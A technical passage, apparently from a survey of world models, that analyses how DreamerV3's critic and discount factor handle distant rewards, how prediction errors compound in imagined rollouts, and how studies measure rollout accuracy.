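The critic therefore learns the value of the corridor from the doors backwards. At first, only rollouts that start near the doors contain a reward. The critic learns the value of the last steps from these, then the value of earlier steps from rollouts that end there, and so on. Even if it fitted each stretch perfectly in one round, it would need seven rounds to cover the 99 steps back to the lamp. If the latent state no longer encodes the lamp's colour, the correct value at step 65 is 0.45 instead of 0.90, and more critic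 training can't raise it.

### How much the critic has to supply

The discount factor determines how much of the return lies beyond the rollout. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted return of $1/(1-0.997)$, or about 333. The first 15 steps contribute 14.7 of that, and the other 95.6 per cent, or $0.997^{15}$, comes later. The $\lambda$-return places about half of its weight on critic estimates from before the end of the rollout, so imagined rewards contribute only 10.5 of the 333.

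| Imagined steps | Weight beyond the rollout, $\gamma=0.99$ | Weight beyond the rollout, $\gamma=0.997$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 15 | 86% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% |
| 333 | 4% | 37% |

The first Dreamer agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 and DreamerV3 uses 0.997, so the newer agent gives more weight to distant rewards and depends more on its critic. These percentages apply to steady rewards, as in many robot control tasks. If an action's rewards all arrive within a few steps, the rollout contains the whole return.

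Short rollouts limit the damage from model errors, which tend to grow with each imagined step, but they leave the critic to estimate most of the return. The critic's training targets contain its own estimates, so its errors can persist. If it overestimates the value of every state by 1, the $\lambda$-return of the first state in a rollout is 0.97 too high, and refitting the critic to that return removes only about 3 per cent of the error. Halving the error would take at least 22 complete refits. An error that is equal everywhere does not harm the actor, because it makes no action look better than another. An error that favours some states over others can last just as long, and it trains the actor to go to those states.

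Lengthening the rollout would not by itself make DreamerV3 rely much less on the critic. With $\lambda=0.95$, even an endless rollout would include only 20 imagined rewards on average before using the critic's estimate, and each refit would remove about 6 per cent of a critic error that is the same in every state. DreamerV3 would also need a higher $\lambda$, and its returns would then add up many more of the model's predictions. At a discount factor of 0.997, a rollout must reach 231 steps to contain half the discount weight.

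DreamerV3 stabilises its critic in several ways. Like the reward head, the critic predicts probabilities over a fixed set of bins and starts with its output weights at zero. An extra loss term pulls its predictions towards those made with a slow moving average of its weights, and half of that average comes from the last 34 updates.

The critic also trains on recorded sequences, with a loss weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones. The recorded rewards actually occurred, which helps where the model predicts rewards badly. The actor may have changed since the recording, so the program uses the imagined return at each recorded state to estimate what the current actor would earn from there. It combines these estimates with the recorded rewards into $\lambda$-returns. Recorded chunks are 64 steps long, but if $\lambda$ is again 0.95, a reward 60 steps ahead has a direct weight of only about 4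 per cent, so most of the information about distant rewards still has to come through the critic's estimates.

### Planning, an actor alone, and Dreamer

In the first Dreamer paper, Hafner and colleagues tested the critic's contribution by comparing three agents that learned the same kind of world model from images. One planned with the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does. Another had no critic and trained an actor to maximise the imagined rewards within the rollout. The third was the complete Dreamer.

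With the critic, Dreamer performed well even at short horizons, and its scores varied less as the horizon changed. At a horizon of 20 steps, it beat both the planner and the actor without a critic on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. Those two methods did well on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as walking, but failed on tasks where the reward comes long after the actions that earn it, such as swinging up a two-link arm. Since the actor without a critic had the same weakness as the planner, Dreamer's advantage comes mainly from the critic, not from replacing search with a trained network.

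The scores for individual tasks show the same pattern. D4PG, the strongest model-free agent in the comparison, learned from 100 million steps, and the other two learned from 5 million.

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 945 | 962 | 968 |
| Walker, run | 626 | 825 | 567 |
| Hopper, stand | 6 | 924 | 930 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 3 | 833 | 681 |
| Cart and pole, swing up, sparse reward | 1 | 812 | 482 |
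| Two-link arm, swing up | 3 | 365 | 92 |
| Average | 332 | 823 | 786 |

D4PG's average covers only 18 of the 20 tasks because D4PG has no scores for the two with a four-legged robot. On those 18 tasks, Dreamer averages 814, so its lead over D4PG is 28 points, not 37.

The average of 332 makes PlaNet look weaker than it was in its own paper, where Hafner and colleagues chose the number of action repeats for each task. For the Dreamer comparison, they reran PlaNet with two repeats on every task. On the cart-and-pole task with dense rewards, this shortened the planning horizon from 96 simulator steps to 24, and the score fell from 821 to 313. Across PlaNet's original six tasks, the average fell from 816 to 529, against 848 for Dreamer. Fewer repeats don't explain the whole drop, because the score for spinning an object with a finger fell from 700 to 495 with two repeats both times. But most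 of Dreamer's lead on these six tasks disappears against PlaNet's original scores, which used task-specific repeats. The stronger evidence for the critic is in the other 14 tasks, where PlaNet often scores close to zero.

Dreamer also trained faster, taking about 3 hours per million steps, while PlaNet took 11 because it had to run its search for every action.

### DreamerV3 and the diamond

Between the first version of their paper in 2023 and its publication in *Nature* in 2025, Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight groups of tasks with the same settings. It outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. On 30 three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks, it trained on 100 million frames and beat two strong model-free agents that trained on 1 billion. It also led on control tasks with camera images. On control tasks with body measurements, the 2023 paper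 reported a new best result, but the *Nature* version, which added TD-MPC2 to the comparison, reported a tie. The search-based agent EfficientZero remained ahead on a benchmark that allows only two hours of Atari play.

DreamerV3 does well on average but fails at some tasks. In the Atari game Skiing, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of a run, and DreamerV3 scores −29,965, worse than random play at −17,098. Its critic did not solve the problem of late rewards there. The failure isn't specific to imagined rollouts, since MuZero and the model-free agent PPO do just as badly.

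DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. None of the three model-free agents used for comparison found any. But at the end of training, only 0.4 per cent of DreamerV3's episodes contained a diamond. Its average return was 9.1, against 7.1 for the best of the others. The task was also easier than the normal game, because crafting took a single action and blocks broke faster.

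*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) treats the diamond as the best illustration of how well Dreamer links actions to distant rewards, but the discount factor suggests a more modest interpretation. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond, while a reward only 1,000 steps away keeps just 5 per cent of its value in DreamerV3. The diamond therefore has practically no influence on the actor at the start of an episode. The agent gets there because the 11 earlier items break the task into shorter stretches, each with its own reward. Learning this without human data is still impressive, but it does not show that 15-step rollouts and a critic can connect an action to a reward 24,000 steps later.

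### What has overtaken DreamerV3

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 episodes. This rate is not comparable with the earlier one, because Dreamer 4 had a harder interface, with mouse movements and key presses, but also 60-minute episodes and 2,541 hours of human play to learn from. The agent first learned to imitate the recorded actions and then improved in imagined rollouts. It crafted an iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond, in 29 per cent of episodes, against 11 per cent for an agent that imitated the same recordings using the vision-language model Gemma 3. Dreamer 4 still has a critic and a discount factor of 0.997. During evaluation, a fixed list of intermediate tasks guides it towards the diamond, so it too works on one short part of the problem at a time.

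In October 2026, AI agents went much further in Minecraft than DreamerV3 had. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs with Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots, and died 605 times. They are general-purpose language models that plan in text and code. They did not learn the game from images or practise in a latent dynamics model, so their result does not test DreamerV3's method.

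According to the 2026 survey, EfficientZero V2, which searches inside a learned model, outperforms DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 Atari and control tasks, and TD-MPC2 outperforms it by more than 40 per cent on average on a set of tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Researchers still use DreamerV3, though. *From Observations to Events* (2026) builds one of its two new agents on it and the other on a newer world model called Simulus.

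How DreamerV3 compares with TD-MPC2 depends on the tasks. When Hafner and colleagues ran both on 20 control tasks, DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 with body measurements as input and beat it with camera images. TD-MPC2 combines a search like PlaNet's with a learned value estimate, so its success suggests that PlaNet's planner was limited mainly by the lack of such an estimate, not by the search. Like Dreamer, TD-MPC2 relies on the value estimate for everything beyond its short rollouts, and the network that produces the estimate learns partly from its own predictions.

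## Why small prediction errors compound

In a 15-step imagined rollout, the model takes its own output as input 14 times. Each prediction is slightly wrong, and the next one starts from that error. The resulting growth in prediction error is called compounding error. Forecasters have long known about this effect, and Lorenz wrote about it in 1972. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on how fast the error can grow, and several papers from 2026 restate that limit for latent models.

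### Error is different from chance

When chance affects the outcome, as with the corridor's coin, even a perfect model can imagine a future that differs from the recorded one, so we have to compare the distribution of imagined futures with the distribution of real ones. Comparing single states is fair when the outcome doesn't depend on chance, as in the simulated pendulum and cart tasks of *Understanding the limits of latent world models*.

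A prediction error carries forward when the next prediction depends on the current one. If the model imagines the robot at position 49 when it should be at 50, the next prediction starts from 49, and the robot stays at least one position behind unless another error happens to push it forward. Errors in predicting coin flips don't compound, because the next flip doesn't depend on the last one. A model that gives a fair coin a 0.6 probability of heads is exactly as wrong at step 15 as at step 1.

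The KL divergence works badly here for comparing the model's predicted distribution with the real one. Say an object moves 1 unit left or right at random, and the model moves it 1.1 units. The predicted positions never coincide with the real ones, so the KL divergence is infinite. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is 1, its maximum. Both values would be the same if the model moved the object 50 units. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the 1.1-unit prediction, it is 0.1.

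### The error recursion

Let $z_k$ be the state that the model infers from real images at step $k$, $\hat z_k$ the imagined state, and $d_k$ the distance between them. Leave chance aside for now, so that the learned transition $F$ returns a single next state. We can split the next error by inserting $F(z_k,a_k)$, the prediction that the model would have made from the right state:

$$d_{k+1}=\|F(\hat z_k,a_k)-z_{k+1}\|\;\le\;\underbrace{\|F(\hat z_k,a_k)-F(z_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{carried over}}+\underbrace{\|F(z_k,a_k)-z_{k+1}\|}_{\text{new}}$$

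The new part is the ordinary one-step prediction error. Call its largest value $e$. The carried-over part depends on how strongly $F$ reacts to a change in its input. If inputs a distance $d$ apart always lead to outputs at most $L\,d$ apart, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $F$, and

$$d_{k+1}\le L\,d_k+e$$

A rollout that starts from the right state has an error of at most $e$ after one step, $(1+L)\,e$ after two, and $(1+L+L^2)\,e$ after three. In general,

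$$d_k\le e\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}L^i$$

This sum equals $k$ if $L=1$ and $(L^k-1)/(L-1)$ otherwise. For a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is:

| Steps | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 455 |

At $L=0.9$, old errors shrink by a tenth per step, so the total never exceeds 0.1. At $L=1$ they add up, as the robot's position errors do. At $L=1.2$ they grow by a fifth per step, which is realistic for a system that is hard to balance. For example, if a weight stands on top of a light one-metre rod, a small tilt soon grows by about 17 per cent every twentieth of a second. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that values of $L$ above 1 are normal in control tasks with chaotic motion or contact between objects.

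$L$ also determines how much a more accurate model helps. Halving $e$ doubles the number of steps before the bound reaches a given size when $L=1$, but adds fewer than four steps when $L=1.2$.

A rollout may also start from a wrong state, for example because an object's speed can't be determined from the images so far. *SJEPA* (2026) accounts for this initial error $d_0$, which contributes up to $L^k d_0$ after $k$ steps. An initial error of 0.05 adds at most 0.01 after 15 steps at $L=0.9$, but up to 0.77 at $L=1.2$. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* isolates the effect in a cart and pole task by using the true simulator for the transitions and corrupting only the encoder. The rollouts still drifted from the states inferred along the real trajectory. The reward could stay high even as they drifted, and a separate network could still recover the physical state from the corrupted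 encoding.

### Assumptions, and why the bound is loose

Asadi and colleagues' theorem covers both deterministic and random environments. It assumes that the one-step error is at most $e$ for every state and action, and that the model and the environment both have Lipschitz constants. The bound holds with the smaller of the two constants, because the derivation works whether we insert the model's response to the real state or the environment's response to the imagined one.

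The choice of constant affects where the model has to be accurate. With the model's constant, $e$ only needs to hold at real states, which the recordings contain, but with the environment's constant, it needs to hold at the imagined states, for which there may be no recording. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the environment's constant, so it has to assume the error is small everywhere the rollout goes. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) measures the error along the real trajectory, which also avoids assuming that one compressed state and an action fully determine the next state.

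These derivations assume the actions are fixed in advance. Dreamer's actor chooses each action from the imagined state, so an error in the state can also change the action, which can increase the error further.

Actual errors usually grow more slowly than the bound because the bound uses the worst case at every step. It is exact for deterministic linear models, as Asadi and colleagues show, but in general it doesn't account for errors that cancel. With $L=1$ and 15 independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is about 0.04, while the bound is 0.15. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the state space, so the table's value of 455 is meaningless if no two states are more than 1 apart.

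A single value of $L$ can't describe every situation either. In a simulated swimming task, *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discriminator, a network trained to recognise when an imagined rollout stops being reliable. From six starting states, two rollouts ran to nearly their full length, two stopped partway and two stopped almost immediately.

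A large $L$ allows errors to grow explosively but does not make such growth likely. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) compared an estimated amplification factor, which plays the role of $L$, with measured errors in models that predict the state of a graph, a set of linked nodes. For 50 nodes in a chain, the factor was 8.7, which would allow an error to grow about $10^{26}$-fold between steps 4 and 32, but the measured error fell slightly. When every node was linked to every other, the factor was 225, but the error at step 32 was only a third of the chain's.

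### From state errors to return errors

An agent needs accurate returns more than accurate states. Suppose a state error of $d$ changes the predicted reward by at most $d$. With $L=1$, the state error after $k$ steps is at most $ke$, so the error in the sum of $H$ rewards is at most

$$e\,(1+2+\dots+H)=\tfrac12\,e\,H(H+1)$$

For $e=0.01$, the bound is 1.2 over 15 steps and 4.65 over 30. Doubling the horizon makes the bound almost four times larger, because a longer rollout contains more rewards and the later ones are less accurate.

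Asadi and colleagues derive the discounted version. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of state error and $\gamma L$ is below 1, the error in a state's value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

At $L=1$ the denominator becomes $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is one over the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, $K_R=1$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is 1,108. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the discounted return can't exceed 333, so this bound gives no information. At $L=0.9$ the bound is 32, which is still informative.

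Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reached the same quadratic growth without assuming that the dynamics are smooth. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the real outcome at each step. We can think of it as the probability that the model departs from reality at that step. Once it has departed, every later reward may be wrong, so an early departure affects nearly the whole return. If the data come from the same behaviour that the agent now follows, the gap between predicted and true return is at most

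$$\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward.

The bound is tighter for rollouts of $k$ steps that start from recorded states, because $k$ replaces one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For Dreamer's 15 steps and a discount factor of 0.997, that makes the model-error term about 22 times smaller. The bound does not cover a critic's errors. It is also tightest at a rollout length of zero, which Janner and colleagues attribute to its pessimism about how models generalise. When they replaced the worst-case assumption with a measured rate of generalisation, short rollouts became worthwhile.

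### From posterior samples to prior samples

The recursion applies to any model that reuses its own predictions. An RSSM also drifts because its sequence model trains on posterior samples, which are corrected using each image, but receives prior samples during a rollout.

Suppose the GRU relies on $z_t$ for the robot's position, and the prior gives the correct next position a probability of 0.95 and the old position 0.05. During training, each image restores the correct position, so the KL term is only 0.05 nats at step 60, the same as at step 6. In a rollout, there are no images to correct a wrong sample, so the next prediction starts from it. After 15 steps, the position is correct in only 46 per cent of rollouts, and the imagined robot is 0.75 positions behind on average, even though the prior is as accurate at each step as it was in training.

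Errors can also take the model into states it never trained on. After several samples from the prior, $h_t$ may take values that no recording produces, and the prior's error there may be much larger than its error on the recordings. The reward head has the same problem, since it trains only on states whose $z_t$ came from the posterior. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports a similar effect in decoders. It compares two versions of a latent model at points where the imagined states had drifted equally far from the inferred ones. The version whose decoder had trained on imagined states had an error of 0.28, against 0.38 for the other. So some of the error in decoded rollouts comes from the decoder rather than the dynamics.

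The PlaNet paper (Hafner et al.) points out that perfect one-step predictions would produce perfect multi-step predictions. But a model of limited capacity has to make trade-offs, and the best model for one step is generally not the best for many. The standard objective does not distinguish between errors that the next image will correct and errors that would ruin a rollout.

### Adding up the mismatch

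The chain rule for KL divergence gives the total mismatch over a rollout. Let $P$ be the distribution of latent sequences inferred from real recordings and $p$ the distribution of imagined ones, both starting from the same state. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P(z_{1:H})\,\|\,p(z_{1:H})\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_P\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P(z_t\mid z_{<t})\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

Each term measures how far the prior is from the best possible prediction at that step. It excludes the part of the training KL due to unpredictable information in the image. The terms are never negative, so mismatches at different steps cannot cancel.

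Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a limit on the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

DreamerV3 stops correcting the prior when the KL at a step is below 1 nat, and in the worst case that entire nat is mismatch. The total variation distance could then be as large as $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, after one step. The bound reaches 1 after two steps, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance is never more than 1. Guaranteeing that no event's probability is off by more than 0.1 over 15 steps would require a total mismatch of at most 0.02 nats, or about 0.0013 nats per step, which is 1/750 of the 1-nat threshold.

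A trained model is usually much better than this worst case, because its KL may contain little or no mismatch, as with the coin. The chain rule also gives the error over a whole sequence, which can overstate the error in a single state. For the model that gives heads a probability of 0.6, the mismatch is 0.02 nats per flip and 0.31 nats over 15 flips. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.39 on the distance, but the prediction for the fifteenth flip is off by only 0.1.

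More seriously, the calculation assumes that the agent acts as it did in the recordings, because $P$ averages over recorded situations. But an actor has to act differently to improve. Janner and colleagues account for this with $\varepsilon_\pi$, the largest total variation distance between the old and new distributions over actions. Their return bound replaces the model error $\varepsilon_m$ with $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi$. If the model's error is 0.01 and the new behaviour differs by 0.05, the sum is 0.11, eleven times the error on recorded behaviour. The bound is pessimistic compared with their measurements, in which the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but rose more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

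### Model exploitation

Choosing actions with a model makes its errors matter more, because the search favours actions whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 action sequences that all have a true return of 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.32 on average, and the planner will choose that sequence even though its true return is 0. The expected overestimate grows as the planner searches more sequences, reaching about 0.39 with 10,000.

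This is model exploitation. In an extreme case, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller survived in a learned model of Doom whose monsters never fired. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls the resulting errors "hallucinating value", a phrase from earlier work on Dyna.

If every sequence's predicted return is within $E$ of its true return, the chosen sequence is at most $2E$ worse than the best one, because the model may overestimate the chosen sequence's return by $E$ and underestimate the best one's by $E$. Song and Cai's bound on planning losses contains the same factor of two. However, the error must stay within $E$ for every sequence the planner considers. A model with a small average error can still badly overestimate the returns of a few sequences, and a search is likely to find those.

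A planner can also exploit the way a latent space measures distance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, studied planners that look for a rollout ending close to a goal state. Such a planner may choose a path that looks short in the latent space but that the robot cannot take in the real environment. In a task called Wall, the original agent succeeded in 52.8 per cent of attempts. Li and colleagues raised this to 83.6 per cent by training the model on multi-step predictions and teaching it which states are reachable within a given number of steps. They made several changes at once, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from these paths alone.

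Collecting new data corrects some of these errors. If Dreamer's actor learns to pursue a reward that doesn't exist, the agent acts on this in the real environment, records the actual reward and trains the world model on it. Underestimated rewards are harder to find, since the agent has little reason to try actions that its model underrates. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't correct either kind of error this way.

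A common safeguard is to train an ensemble of transition models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. Janner and colleagues found that combining an ensemble with short rollouts was enough to keep the policy from exploiting model errors in their control tasks. The safeguard fails if all the models make the same mistake, as Kwon and colleagues' five transition networks did with obstacles. Their simulated car avoided all 28 obstacles when the program supplied the obstacles' coordinates, but none of nine without the coordinates and the driving aids that used them. The second test removed six aids at once, including a steering reflex, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the model's predictions.

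### Does latent prediction compound less than pixel prediction?

The error recursion is the same in latent space as in image space, so predicting latents reduces compounding error only if it makes the one-step error or $L$ smaller. Training an encoder to reconstruct images doesn't guarantee either, although the DreamerV2 paper suggested that compact predictions accumulate less error than predicted images, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists latent prediction as a first defence against compounding error.

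*Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) compares the same dynamics network on two kinds of state. The error in the predicted images stayed near zero over long rollouts when the network used the environment's true state, but grew rapidly when it used the latent state of a standard variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained mainly to reconstruct images. Situations that were close together in the real environment could be far apart in the latent space, which made even simple dynamics hard to learn.

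Shah and Shrestha compared latent prediction with direct prediction on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system that they represented with 64 numbers. They measured how long a forecast lasted before its normalised error reached 0.5 and averaged each result over three training runs.

| Model | Time until the error reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Latent, decoder not trained on rollouts | 3.87 |
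| Latent, decoder trained on rollouts | 6.97 |
| Direct prediction of the 64 numbers, trained on its own rollouts | 7.00 |

The latent space gave no advantage over direct prediction, while training the decoder on rollouts made a large difference. Compactness did matter among the latent models. Without decoder training on rollouts, widening the latent state from 16 to 48 numbers shortened Shah and Shrestha's forecasts from 3.00 to 2.27 time units. The network that predicted the dynamics also grew with the latent state, so width may not be the only cause. The system is fully visible and tiny compared with an image, so the comparison is weak evidence about video, where direct prediction is much harder.

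Other evidence is less direct. *SkyJEPA* (2026) uses a latent space for a small drone, partly to avoid the compounding errors of direct prediction. But its input is an estimate of the drone's physical state, so it doesn't compare latent prediction with pixel prediction. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, 2020) compared design choices in agents that plan from images. It found that using a latent space had little effect on task performance, while predicting future images improved performance significantly over predicting rewards alone. This weakens the case for latent prediction but doesn't settle it, because models with similar task scores can differ in rollout error.

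Latent prediction remains the better choice for PlaNet and Dreamer because it takes much less computation than generating images. There is only weak evidence that it also slows the growth of errors. The quality of the latent space and how the model is trained seem to matter more.

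## How far ahead rollouts stay accurate

The error bounds describe the worst case, so researchers have to test a particular model to find out how long it stays accurate. They usually compare an open-loop rollout with the recording. Results vary widely. PlaNet's model predicted images of a running robot accurately for 50 steps, while DreamerV3's latent predictions for a pole on a cart missed more than a third of the variation between episodes after 10 steps. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, and part from what each test measures.

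### Predicted videos and simulator probes

In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images from a test episode and had it generate the rest. They call its predictions "pixel-accurate" for 50 steps on the cheetah task, in which a two-legged robot runs. Each step repeats an action four times in the simulator, so the rollout covers 200 simulator steps. The 50 steps are about four times the 12 that PlaNet's planner looks ahead. The DreamerV3 paper includes the same kind of test for a three-dimensional maze and a four-legged robot, with 45 predicted frames after five real ones.

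These videos are good evidence that a model can follow large, visible movements, but weaker evidence of anything else, because they show only a few examples and an image can be right almost everywhere while missing the small object that decides the reward. In a maze, a model cannot reliably predict what lies behind a corner it has never seen, so a wrong frame may still be a reasonable guess. PlaNet's test episodes also came from the same agent as its training data, with the same kind of noise added to the actions, so the videos don't show how accurately the model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour.

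Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the latent state contains information that a single image hides. They froze the model and trained small networks, called probes, to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from the latent state. In open-loop rollouts, the probes could still recover most of this information well beyond the planning horizon. Probes don't use the image decoder, so its errors can't distort the result. But the result shows only that a trained network can extract the information, not that the reward head or the planner uses it.

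### Which systems are hard to predict

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, changed one property of a system at a time to see which ones make errors compound. Their models were ordinary neural networks that predict the next physical state from the current state and action, without images or memory. The main test system has a state of three numbers:

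$$s_{t+1}=A\,s_t+B\,a_t+\omega_t$$

Here $\omega_t$ is a small random disturbance, and all the eigenvalues of the matrix $A$ equal a chosen number $\rho$. The effect of a disturbance eventually dies out if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows if $\rho$ is above 1. For each setting, Lambert and colleagues trained on 100 trajectories and tested on 100 others.

Stability had the largest effect on prediction error. When the system was clearly stable, the error soon settled at a constant level. The error rose quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. More noise made the predictions worse but did not make them diverge faster. Enlarging the state from 3 numbers to 81 had little effect on how quickly errors compounded, as long as the larger matrix $A$ did not amplify the state more strongly.

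The random actions were the second-largest source of error. The program drew a new matrix $B$ for every trajectory, so the model could not predict an action's effect. When Lambert and colleagues set $B$ to zero, the error fell about a hundredfold. A recurrent model could in principle infer a hidden factor like $B$ from the first few steps and store it in $h_t$, but these models had no memory.

An error curve can be flat even when the predictions are poor. In the simulated robot tasks, errors usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the three-number system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks.

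Accuracy over 15 steps on one robot is a poor guide to accuracy over 15 steps on another. Lambert and colleagues also trained models on recorded flights of a 27-gram quadrotor, and the models trained on data from a lower control frequency were more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time.

### Error curves for RSSMs

Studies that plot an RSSM's error against rollout length generally find that the error rises within the 15 steps that Dreamer uses. *DWM-RO* (2025) uses an RSSM to help run a radio network of satellites and ground stations. The normalised error stayed below 0.13 for observations and 0.15 for rewards in rollouts of up to five steps, then climbed steadily. The agent therefore trains on five-step rollouts.

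*Tape* (2026) tests agents on cellular automata, whose cells change according to simple local rules, and then switches to rules absent from training. For a DreamerV3-style model, the switch raised the one-step error only from 0.12 to 0.15, but the rollout error had grown about fourfold by step 16. Planning with the true rules solved about 18.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 3.6 per cent for the learned model. Since planning failed on most tasks even with the true rules, prediction error explains only part of the agent's poor score.

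Error curves from different models are hard to compare because the models may predict different quantities. *Embodied Graph* (2026) therefore divides each model's error by its own error at the first imagined step. On this measure, DreamerV3 drifts much faster than an RSSM whose state represents objects and the relations between them. However, the measure leaves out the size of the first error, so a model whose first prediction is poor can still look stable.

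*HaM-World* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It compares a new world model of that name with TD-MPC2 on a task with a simulated finger, averaging over three training runs:

| Steps ahead | HaM-World error | TD-MPC2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 3.58 |
| 7 | 2.53 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| 15 | 7.70 | 3.78 |
| 20 | 11.55 | 3.90 |

HaM-World was more accurate than TD-MPC2 at steps 3 and 7, although its error grew 3.5-fold between them while TD-MPC2's grew by only 4 per cent. TD-MPC2 became the more accurate model between steps 7 and 10. The planners in this comparison look at most seven steps ahead, so HaM-World is the better model for them. DreamerV3 had the largest error at every horizon, rising from 7.20 to 80.20.

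Another option is to divide the model's error by the error of a trivial prediction. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) does this for a latent world model that is not an RSSM, where the trivial prediction is that nothing moves. The model's error was 6.6 per cent of the trivial prediction's after one planner step and 18.9 per cent after 15, which cover 75 environment steps. The planner imagined only 25 environment steps while pursuing goals 100 steps away, so the paper attributes failures on distant goals to the planning objective, not the model. This ratio gives a sense of scale that the first-step ratio lacks, but it can make a model look better when things move a lot, because the trivial prediction then gets worse. The test could not extend to 20 planner steps, because that needs 102 frames and the recorded episodes have at most 101.

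### Isolating the cost of feeding predictions back

None of these ratios separates two reasons why a prediction may be wrong at step 15. The step itself may be hard to predict, or the model may have started it from a flawed state. *SkyJEPA* measures the second effect with what it calls the compounding ratio:

$$\mathrm{CR}_k=\frac{\text{error at step } k \text{ in an open-loop rollout}}{\text{error at step } k \text{ when the model receives the true past}}$$

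Teacher forcing means giving the model the true past at every step. In the corridor, a model that moves the robot correctly 95 per cent of the time has an average position error of 0.05 under teacher forcing. Fifteen steps into a rollout, the robot is 0.75 positions behind on average, so the ratio of rollout error to teacher-forced error is 15. For the coin, the ratio is 1 because guesses match the recording half the time with or without teacher forcing.

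On a quadrotor, SkyJEPA's ratio reached about 1.4 after 60 steps, or three seconds of flight, while a model that predicted the drone's physical state directly reached about 2.4. Below about ten steps, SkyJEPA had the higher ratio, but both errors are small there, so a tiny change in the denominator changes the ratio a lot. SkyJEPA is not an RSSM. It has a deterministic latent state, and its training includes 20-step rollouts, so we can't infer DreamerV3's ratio from these results.

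The same calculation would suit an RSSM well. It would divide the error of a full rollout from the prior by the error of one-step predictions from posterior states, which the KL term trains directly. Both errors should be reported with the ratio, because a model that is inaccurate at every horizon can also have a ratio near 1.

### Latent rollout consistency

In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test whether the imagined state matches the state that the same model infers from the real observations. Their score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is the share of the variation between episodes that the imagined states account for, so a perfect rollout scores 100 per cent. They ran DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a newer decoder-free model called LeWorldModel on three simple simulated systems, with four training runs for each combination of model, system and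 type of input. The test set contained 1,000 episodes of random actions.

On the cart and pole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2 per cent after 10 steps and 81.9 per cent after 30 with the physical state as input. With camera images, it scored only 63.8 per cent after 10 steps, partly because velocity is not directly visible in them. Across models, probe errors for positions were 0 to 7 per cent of a shuffled baseline in most cases, while errors for velocities were 3 to 22 per cent.

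To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models the true velocities along with the images. TD-MPC2's score after 10 steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent, but DreamerV3's fell from 63.8 to 37.9. They suggest that DreamerV3 got worse because its posterior received the velocities but its prior, the only part a rollout can use, did not. If so, better input to the posterior can make the rollout worse by giving the prior more to predict.

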